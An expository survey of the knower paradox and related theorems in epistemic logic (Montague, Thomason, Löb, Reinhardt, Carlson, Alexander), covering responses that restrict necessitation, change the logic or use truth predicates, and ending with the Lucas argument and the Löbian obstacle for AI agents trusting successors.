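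Alexander's answer draws on Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematical knowledge. A mathematician might be convinced that mathematics is sound by an argument from outside it, perhaps an empirical one, and still doubt that mathematics can prove its own soundness. That is plausible if K means "provable by this mathematician". But the mathematician then knows, in some wider sense, that K is factive, and one can ask whether knowledge in that wider sense is known to be factive. Widening the sense again to answer this would lead back to something like Anderson's levels.

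### Restricting necessitation

For Montague's theorem, giving up knowledge of factivity means restricting necessitation, and the choice of restriction matters. John Myhill suggested in 1960 applying the rule only to arithmetical sentences. Alexander objects that a theory can correctly include both an arithmetical truth that an arithmetician cannot prove, such as the consistency of arithmetic, and the statement that the arithmetician does not know it. Myhill's rule then lets the theory prove that the arithmetician does know it, which makes the theory inconsistent. A better restriction depends on which axioms a proof uses, because the usual defence of necessitation is that the knower could follow the proof, and for that the knower must know its axioms.

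Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, gives a different reason to restrict necessitation. Dean reconstructs the theorem in a language that can express both "t is a proof of φ" and "there is a proof of φ", and splits the basis of necessitation into several principles about proofs. The unrestricted rule includes a principle about how the two expressions interact, which Dean considers intuitively invalid. This reason for rejecting the unrestricted rule doesn't rest on the contradiction alone. However, it applies most directly to provability, and someone who thinks that knowledge goes beyond proof may not accept it for K.

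### Changing the logic

Jerzak keeps the principles about knowledge and rejects the step from F to G. In that step, ¬K(⌜G⌝) is concluded because assuming K(⌜G⌝) leads to a contradiction. This is reductio ad absurdum, which is not generally valid in Jerzak's logic.

The logic has three values, 0, ½ and 1. The value of a negation is 1 minus the value of the negated sentence. A conjunction has the lower of the values of its two parts, and a disjunction has the higher. An argument is valid if its conclusion has value 1 whenever all its premises do. A sentence with value ½ can therefore imply a contradiction without its negation following, because the negation also has value ½.

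The knowledge predicate combines an operator with a truth predicate, so K(⌜φ⌝) means that φ is true at every world compatible with what the knower knows. Perlis derived a contradiction from this combination in classical logic. The truth predicate is Saul Kripke's. Sentences about truth start with value ½ and get value 1 or 0 only once the sentences they are about have one of those values. In the finished model, "φ is true" has the same value as φ, and K(⌜φ⌝) has the lowest value that φ takes at any accessible world.

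G cannot have value 0 at any world. If it did, K(⌜G⌝) would have value 1 there, and since every world is accessible from itself, G would have value 1 there too. G cannot have value 1 either, because K(⌜G⌝) would then have value 0, which requires some accessible world where G has value 0. So G has value ½ at every world.

Factivity now needs a different conditional, because the usual definition of "if φ then ψ" as "not φ, or ψ" gives F, and even "if G then G", the value ½. Jerzak borrows Hartry Field's conditional, whose value is revised in stages. At each successor stage, the conditional gets 1 if the antecedent's value was no higher than the consequent's at the stage before, and 0 otherwise. A conditional whose value never settles gets ½. Since the value of K(⌜φ⌝) is never higher than that of φ, every instance of factivity settles at 1 at every world, and so is also known.

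Closure survives in a modified form, in which any sentence derivable in the new logic from a known sentence is itself known. Purely arithmetical sentences always have value 0 or 1, so classical reasoning about them still extends knowledge. But Kaplan and Montague's closure principle, which also covers classical derivations about K, fails because F is known and classically implies G, but "G is known" has value ½. Jerzak says that the theory preserves the spirit of the principle. This is fair, since the intuition behind closure is that correct reasoning extends knowledge, and the dispute is about whether this reasoning is correct. The modified closure also holds only as a rule, so a derivation of ψ from φ does not in general establish the conditional "if φ is known, ψ is known".

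A less obvious drawback of Jerzak's view is that he can assert neither that G is known nor that it isn't. He regards the reader's knowledge of such sentences as indeterminate. Those who reject closure or known factivity can say that G is true and nobody knows it.

Jerzak is much more confident about the starred sentence than about arithmetic. In arithmetic, an instance of factivity might look like K(587) → ∃x(x = 0), where 587 is the code of the sentence on the right. To know this instance, one has to know how the coding works and have decoded the number. Reflecting on the concept of knowledge isn't enough, so the claim that every instance is known applies at best to an idealised mathematician.

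Even that mathematician faces a problem. Gödel argued that either no finitely axiomatised theory captures all the mathematics humans could in principle know, or there are mathematical truths humans could never know. Jerzak's models make every mathematical truth known, which suits people who accept the first option. Suppose instead that the knowable truths are exactly the theorems of one such theory. If every instance of factivity is known, this theory proves that 0 = 1 is not known. That comes close to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. An outright contradiction follows only if the theory also proves that all its theorems are known, but Jerzak concedes that people who hold this view have reason to doubt that factivity is known before they doubt classical logic.

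JC Beall and Graham Priest instead accept the contradiction, a position called dialetheism. Ricardo Santos defends this response to the knower against the main objections, according to an abstract on PhilArchive.

### Stating factivity with a truth predicate

Another possibility is to keep classical logic, closure and necessitation and change the way factivity is stated. Gorbow (2025), in *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge*, does this in a system called KT, for knowledge and truth. It has a separate truth predicate T and the axiom

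for every sentence x, K(x) → T(x).

This says that whatever is known is true, and by necessitation it is itself known.

By Montague's theorem, a consistent system with necessitation cannot keep the old form for every sentence, and the theorem's proof rules out F, K(⌜G⌝) → G, in particular. KT does prove K(⌜G⌝) → T(⌜G⌝). If it also proved T(⌜G⌝) → G, it would prove F, so it cannot prove T(⌜G⌝) → G.

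KT takes its account of truth from FS, a theory by Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard. In FS the truth predicate commutes with the logical vocabulary so, for example, a negation is true exactly when the negated sentence is not true. Two rules let one infer T(⌜φ⌝) from φ and φ from T(⌜φ⌝). Like necessitation, they apply only to theorems, not to suppositions.

Under these rules, KT proves neither that G is known nor that G is unknown, because either proof would lead to a contradiction. If KT proved that G is unknown, it would prove G, and by necessitation it would also prove that G is known. If KT proved that G is known, it would prove G, and therefore that G is unknown.

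Gorbow considers the new axiom a more faithful version of factivity, since the traditional principle, that knowledge requires truth, itself mentions truth. But people also use the principle to get from "she knows that it is raining" to "it is raining", which requires a step from the truth of the sentence to the sentence itself. KT often allows this step. Gorbow explains that FS proves T(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for roughly those sentences that one could also write in a language with a hierarchy of truth predicates. An additional axiom, that something is known to be true exactly when it is truly known, extends this to many sentences about knowledge. KT gives factivity in the old form for all of these sentences. So although KT's language has no levels, something like levels helps determine where factivity works as people expect.

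The models behind KT start with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true at each world and revise it repeatedly. Each new guess counts as true whatever holds given the previous one. A sentence is known at a world if the guess counts it as true at all accessible worlds. With only one world, the guess about G flips at every revision. At every second stage, "G is known" and "G is true" both hold, but G does not. These stages satisfy the new axiom, but it is hard to call this knowledge factive.

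KT also inherits a defect of FS, its ω-inconsistency. For some property, FS proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for every number, but also proves that some number lacks it. No contradiction follows, because no single proof can combine infinitely many results. But neither FS nor KT has a model whose only numbers are the ordinary ones. Since numbers represent sentences, every model of KT also contains extra "sentences" that nobody could write down.

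Gorbow defends KT on the grounds that any proof uses only finitely many axioms and rule applications, and finitely many revisions produce a model over the ordinary numbers that satisfies all of them. This shows that KT is consistent and gives each of its proofs a sensible interpretation. But it doesn't give "known" and "true" a single interpretation over the ordinary numbers that fits the whole theory, and a philosopher who wants to learn from KT what knowledge is might reasonably ask for one.

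KT cannot include positive introspection for all sentences either. If G were known, the agent would know by introspection that G is known, and by deduction from G that G is not known, and so would know a contradiction. Hence G is not known. This proves G, and by necessitation G is then known, which is a contradiction. But KT does let us define common knowledge by self-reference: φ is common knowledge in a group if every member knows φ and knows that it is common knowledge. Gorbow objects to typed hierarchies partly because they hinder such definitions.

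### Whether the liar should decide the matter

Jerzak and Gorbow both treat the knower paradox as partly a problem about truth, whereas Maitzen and Alexander revise only their claims about knowledge. Jerzak argues that anyone who changes logic to save the truth schema should use the same logic for knowledge. He also argues that those who keep classical logic must decide which half of the schema to give up and, separately, what to do about the principles of knowledge.

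The demand for a single solution does not by itself favour a new logic, since KT also treats the two paradoxes together and is classical. One classical account of truth even mirrors Alexander's account of knowledge. It keeps T(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every φ and gives up the converse. For the liar sentence L, it asserts T(⌜L⌝) → L but denies that this conditional is true, just as Alexander asserts F but denies that the agent knows it. It is ordinary to assert something while denying that a particular agent knows it, but very odd to assert something while denying that it is true. This is a good reason to accept a solution to the knower that would be unattractive for the liar.

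The disagreement over closure is about why it fails. Jerzak thinks it could fail only because an agent has limited computing power. If so, giving up closure cannot solve the paradox for an idealised reasoner, or for ordinary readers, who can all follow the few lines it takes to derive G from F. Closure would have to fail for someone who has competently deduced G from F and believes G because of that deduction. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* describes a now popular version of the principle on which such a person knows the conclusion, provided they know the premise throughout. An opponent of closure might answer that working out G makes people lose their knowledge of F. But if F is no longer known, the principle that has failed is knowledge of factivity.

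## What a reasoner can know about itself

Thomason's theorem of 1980 shows that the knower paradox also affects a reasoner that reflects only on its beliefs, even though beliefs can be false. A reasoner has self-trust if it believes every instance of B(⌜φ⌝) → φ, where B(⌜φ⌝) means "the reasoner believes φ". If a reasoner with self-trust, positive introspection and closure (here for any number of premises) also believes Robinson arithmetic and all logical truths, then it believes every sentence. The proof uses a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence".

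1. The reasoner believes S ↔ ¬B(⌜S⌝), because arithmetic proves it.
2. It believes B(⌜S⌝) → S, by self-trust.
3. Lines 1 and 2 imply both ¬B(⌜S⌝) and S, so it believes both, by closure.
4. Since it believes S, it believes B(⌜S⌝), by positive introspection.
5. It now believes a contradiction, and by closure it believes everything.

No contradiction follows about the reasoner itself, only within its beliefs. If it had knowledge instead, factivity would make the contradiction true.

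The proof uses self-trust only once, for S, so it is not enough to reply that no sensible person thinks all their beliefs are true. A better reply is that S is a bad sentence to trust oneself about, because believing S makes it false. Given line 1, B(⌜S⌝) → S is equivalent to S. Perhaps, then, the reasoner could withhold self-trust from S and a few similar sentences, and keep it for everything else.

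### Löb's theorem

That compromise fails because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. It concerns Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds induction to Robinson arithmetic. Let Prov(⌜φ⌝) be the arithmetical formula for "PA proves φ". It satisfies three derivability conditions:

- If PA proves φ, then PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝).
- PA proves Prov(⌜φ → ψ⌝) → (Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜ψ⌝)).
- PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → Prov(⌜Prov(⌜φ⌝)⌝).

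These correspond to necessitation, closure and positive introspection. Löb's theorem is that if PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then PA proves φ. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to obtain a sentence M such that M ↔ (Prov(⌜M⌝) → φ).

1. Suppose PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ.
2. By the first two conditions, PA proves that Prov(⌜M⌝) implies Prov(⌜Prov(⌜M⌝)⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).
3. By the third condition, Prov(⌜M⌝) also implies Prov(⌜Prov(⌜M⌝)⌝). So PA proves Prov(⌜M⌝) → Prov(⌜φ⌝).
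4. With line 1, PA proves Prov(⌜M⌝) → φ. This is equivalent to M, so PA proves M.
5. By the first condition PA proves Prov(⌜M⌝), and with line 4 it proves φ.

If φ is 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Proving Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝) → 0 = 1 amounts to proving that PA is consistent, and PA can do that only if it also proves 0 = 1.

The entry *Löb's theorem* on the Alignment Forum points out that the theorem holds for every predicate that satisfies the derivability conditions. Belief can be such a predicate. Suppose a reasoner believes PA, has closure and positive introspection, and believes that it has them. Then it believes B(⌜φ⌝) → φ only when it already believes φ. This applies even to ordinary sentences, such as a conjecture about prime numbers that its beliefs don't settle. Raymond Smullyan called such reasoners modest because they trust themselves only about the particular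 things they already believe.

Thomason's theorem makes weaker assumptions than Löb's theorem, since the reasoner must have closure and positive introspection but need not believe that it has them. Löb's theorem has a stronger conclusion because it rules out self-trust even for individual sentences.

### Knowledge as provability

Prov is also an example of a factive predicate that satisfies closure and necessitation. Whatever PA proves is true, so every instance of Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves such an instance only when it proves φ. Montague's theorem doesn't apply because it requires every instance to be a theorem.

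Robert Solovay described this situation exactly in 1976, using two logics in which □ stands for "PA proves that". GL consists of the formulas that PA proves whichever arithmetical sentences replace their letters. Its characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. GLS consists of the formulas that are true under every such replacement, whether or not PA proves them. It adds □φ → φ to GL and drops necessitation, so □(□φ → φ) does not follow.

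De Vos and colleagues prefer GLS to Anderson's levels as a solution to the knower paradox because GLS has a single notion of knowledge. They add that GLS attributes no knowledge to the mathematician beyond what PA proves. But this is also the proposal's weakness, because anyone who accepts GLS accepts that PA proves only truths, and the mathematician does not know that. People who can follow the paradox are more like someone who accepts GLS than like the mathematician it describes.

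De Vos and colleagues themselves give examples in which knowledge and provability differ. Mathematicians know that PA's Gödel sentence is true, though PA doesn't prove it. The same holds for a strengthened version of the finite Ramsey theorem, a result about colouring sets of numbers. Conversely, Catalan's conjecture of 1844, that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive powers, was not known to be true until it was proved in 2002, though De Vos and colleagues assume that it was provable in PA all along.

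If "known" means "knowable by an ideal mathematician", the Catalan example poses no problem. The Gödel sentence is harder to deal with, because the usual reason for accepting it is that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove about itself. A stronger theory would prove PA's Gödel sentence but would have a Gödel sentence of its own that it could not prove. Provability is therefore a good model of a reasoner that accepts certain axioms and has no view about their soundness, but a poor model of people who reflect on what they accept.

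### Machines that know their own program

A reasoner like this is a machine, in the sense that a computer program could list everything it knows. Logicians have studied whether such a machine could know which program it is. They used a language that adds a knowledge operator to Peano arithmetic, so the diagonal lemma does not directly produce a knower sentence.

Number the programs, and let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists. "⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e" is then an ordinary arithmetical sentence. A machine knows that it is program e if it knows every instance of

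Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e

Suppose a machine is factive, meaning that everything it knows is true. Suppose also that it knows arithmetic and whatever follows logically from what it knows. William Reinhardt showed in the 1980s that such a machine cannot know both its own code and that it is factive. Alexander (2018) gives a short proof in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*.

1. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence H with H ↔ ⌜H⌝ ∉ W_e.
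2. KH ↔ ⌜H⌝ ∈ W_e, because the machine is program e.
3. So H ↔ ¬KH.
4. KH → H, by factivity. With line 3, this gives H and ¬KH.
5. The machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, so it can derive H too. Hence KH, which contradicts line 4.

Line 3 is the knower sentence again. The operator K avoids the paradox because no arithmetical predicate has the same range, but a machine that knows its own program has found one that does. The machine can use this predicate to construct the self-referring sentence that the grammar of K was supposed to exclude.

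Either piece of knowledge is possible without the other. Alexander simplifies a construction by Timothy Carlson and Stewart Shapiro to get a machine that knows its own factivity. Let Σ be the axioms for a factive machine that knows arithmetic, together with arithmetic itself. Define Kφ to be true when φ is true and Σ proves φ. The definition isn't circular, because φ is shorter than Kφ, so we can settle the truth of sentences in order of length. Factivity holds by definition, and it is an axiom of Σ, so Σ proves it and the machine knows it.

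Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine could also know that it is some program, without knowing which. More precisely, for each formula φ(x), the machine would know that some program lists exactly the numbers x for which it knows φ(x). Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000, using results about the structure of the ordinal numbers.

Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructs the opposite case. For each number n, take a theory Σ(n) with these axioms:

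- Peano arithmetic, and the principles that the machine knows logical truths and has closure and positive introspection;
- the claim that the machine knows exactly what program n lists;
- the claim that the machine knows each of these axioms.

The axioms of Σ(n) do not include factivity. Given n, one can compute the number f(n) of a program that lists everything Σ(n) proves. Since f is computable, Kleene's recursion theorem implies that for some n, programs n and f(n) list the same things. For that n, program n lists exactly the consequences of Σ(n), a theory according to which the machine knows exactly what program n lists.

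Suppose the machine knows exactly the consequences of Σ(n). The claim about program n is then true, and so are the other axioms, so the machine is factive for the same reason as Alexander's earlier agent. By Reinhardt's theorem, it cannot know that it is factive. Adding factivity to Σ(n) as an axiom would not repair the construction, because showing that this axiom is true would require having already shown that all the axioms are true.

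This trade-off depends on treating K as an operator. If K were a predicate, the 1960 paradox would prevent any machine with closure and knowledge of arithmetic from knowing that its knowledge is factive, whatever it knew about its own program. Carlson's half of the result would be lost, but Alexander's construction would still work.

### Groups of machines

A machine that cannot know its own factivity might still know another's. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) considers infinitely many machines arranged in a well-founded order, in which no chain goes down forever. There are factive machines that each know the exact programs of all the machines, including their own, and the factivity of every machine below them. There are also factive machines that each know their own factivity and that of every machine below them, but know the exact programs only of the machines below. Each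 of these knows only that the remaining machines, itself included, are each some program.

A loop of two machines shows why the order matters. Suppose machines A and B each know both programs and know that the other is factive. Since B knows that A is factive, B knows that A doesn't know 0 = 1. A can work out from B's program that B knows this, and since A knows that B is factive, A concludes that A doesn't know 0 = 1. Because A knows its own program, it has proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

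An infinite descending chain contains no such loop, and whether it allows the two arrangements depends on what the machines can express. Alexander proves that both arrangements fail for every order with such a chain if the machines also know some basic facts about computable ordinals. If their language lacks the vocabulary for those facts, some orders with infinite descending chains do allow both, though the proof doesn't identify one. As with Anderson's levels, the machines are mostly confident in the knowledge of those below them.

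### The Lucas argument

J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. If your mind were equivalent to a Turing machine, he reasoned, a program could list all the mathematical sentences you accept and everything that follows from them. The theorem would then provide a true sentence missing from the list. But you can see that this sentence is true by following Gödel's reasoning, so you accept it and it must be on the list, which is a contradiction.

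Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, objects that Lucas's argument against mechanism assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge. The knower paradox uses much the same assumption, that you come to know a sentence by competently deducing it from things you know, to reach a contradiction without any premise about machines. Lucas therefore can't simply blame the contradiction in his own argument on the premise that the mind is a machine.

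A defender of Lucas might answer that the missing sentence is purely arithmetical, while G is about knowledge. But to see that the missing sentence is true, you have to know that everything you accept is consistent, which is a form of self-trust. To write the sentence down, you also have to know which program lists your beliefs. Carlson's theorem shows that a machine can know that it is factive and that it is some program. So even if you know that your mathematical knowledge is factive, it follows only that you don't know which program you are.

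One reader of Schwarz's post suggested that no predicate added to arithmetic could express what "know" expresses in English. Schwarz replied that this would be a dramatic conclusion, since no language with elementary arithmetic could then have a word for knowledge.

Another reader proposed that nobody knows G because G is too long to grasp. It would take up many lines if written out in full, and one can know that an inscription is true without believing what it states. Schwarz answered that one version of G is just an equation in whole numbers. That answer is weak because it relies on a theorem that applies only if a program could list what the person knows, which Schwarz had deliberately not assumed. The better answer, which the reader had anticipated, is that the paradox would return for a cleverer being that could grasp G.

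The same reader suspected that the paradox was only a version of the liar paradox. If we replace "known" with "true, and the sky is blue", the new notion is also factive, and reasoning like the knower argument proves that the sky is not blue, provided one may infer from a sentence that it is true. Schwarz agreed that paradoxes about knowledge are less surprising because knowledge entails truth, and therefore cares more about belief.

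Schwarz's argument about belief doesn't assume that you believe everything that follows from your beliefs. Let BC apply to whatever PA can derive from sentences you believe. If a program could list your beliefs, then BC satisfies the derivability conditions. If your beliefs are also consistent with PA, then by Löb's theorem ¬BC(⌜0 = 1⌝), which expresses that consistency, doesn't follow from them, so you don't believe it. Schwarz concluded that you can't consistently believe that your mathematical beliefs are consistent.

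The reader found a gap in this, which Schwarz conceded. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" without believing the arithmetical sentence that corresponds to it. There may also be a trivial reason for not believing that sentence. If you have finitely many arithmetical beliefs, the obvious way to define B is to list their codes. Any sentence containing that list has a larger code than any code on the list, so it isn't one of your beliefs. This explains why you don't believe the sentence, but it doesn't explain why the sentence doesn't follow from your beliefs, which is what both of them found surprising.

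The reader's last suggestion was a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not consistent with what I know", which seemed harder to explain as a version of the liar paradox. But a sentence is inconsistent with what an ideal reasoner knows exactly when the reasoner knows its negation. The suggested sentence is therefore Kaplan and Montague's original sentence D, and the contradiction it produces depends just as much on factivity.

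Schwarz takes the paradoxes to show that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent. The objection to Lucas requires only that some principle about self-knowledge must fail, and that Lucas has given no reason to think it isn't the one his argument uses.

### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised a practical version of the problem, which they called the Löbian obstacle. It concerns an artificial agent that acts only when it can prove, in some theory T, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule, the agent has to prove that whatever T proves to be safe is in fact safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. The agent would therefore have to check each of the successor's decisions itself, which defeats the purpose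 of building a successor.

An agent that reasons in T together with "T is sound" can approve a successor that reasons in T. That successor can only approve one that reasons in a weaker theory, so if the ordering of theories by strength is well-founded, the line of successors must end.

The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that trust doesn't require a proof of soundness. Soundness depends on how formulas relate to what they are about, and rules for manipulating formulas can't guarantee that relation. For example, a chess program whose rules omit castling may reason flawlessly and still reach false conclusions. On this view, every agent has to believe that its logic is sound, and that belief has to come from outside the logic. Once it has that belief, it can accept proofs in that logic from any source, including a successor.

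This works for an agent that delegates only the search for proofs. But if the outside belief influences what the agent does, the agent is in effect reasoning with its logic plus that belief. A successor that makes decisions the same way, including decisions about further successors, also needs the belief. The original agent trusts the logic, but it has no similar reason to trust the logic and the belief together.

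Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, proposes changing the logic of knowledge and belief. Standard systems such as S4 and S5 include or imply positive introspection, and adding self-referring sentences to them yields Löb's theorem. The theorem leads to contradiction when combined with either factivity or the axiom that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach's two logics drop positive introspection. One adds the principle that if an agent believes φ, its beliefs do not rule out that it knows φ. The other requires only that, if the agent believes φ, its knowledge does not rule this out.

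Ahrenbach gives a possible-worlds model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief. But both logics keep factivity and necessitation for knowledge, which are all Montague's proof needs once G ↔ ¬KG is a theorem. If the logics allow such sentences, as Ahrenbach insists they should, they are inconsistent despite being "Löb-safe". Without them, S4 and S5 were already safe. For belief, by contrast, distribution, consistency and necessitation can hold together even with self-reference, since the truth predicate of Friedman and Sheard's theory FS satisfies all three.

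### Which idealisations matter

Not all of these results depend on closure, so they can't all be dismissed on the grounds that no real reasoner satisfies it. They also differ in their other assumptions.

| Result | What it requires, besides arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Thomason | closure, positive introspection and self-trust |
| Löb, applied to belief | closure and positive introspection, and the belief that one has both |
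| Reinhardt | closure, factivity, and knowledge of one's factivity and program |
| Schwarz, on belief | consistency with PA, and beliefs that a program could list |

Cross (2001), in *A Theorem Concerning Syntactical Treatments Of Nonidealized Belief*, also proves a result similar to Thomason's without assuming closure or any other idealisation of belief. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that limits the length of proofs, so the theorem doesn't depend on unlimited time for proofs either. He used it to design programs that read each other's code, where each cooperates if it can prove that the other will.

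These results also treat a reasoner's beliefs as a fixed set, which may be a more important simplification. Perlis suggests that a remedy may depend partly on distinguishing static from dynamic notions of belief. In Thomason's proof, the reasoner believes S and also believes that it does not believe S. A reasoner whose beliefs change could conclude S, notice that it now believes S, and withdraw the conclusion. It would never have to hold both beliefs at once, but it would never finish drawing the consequences of its beliefs.
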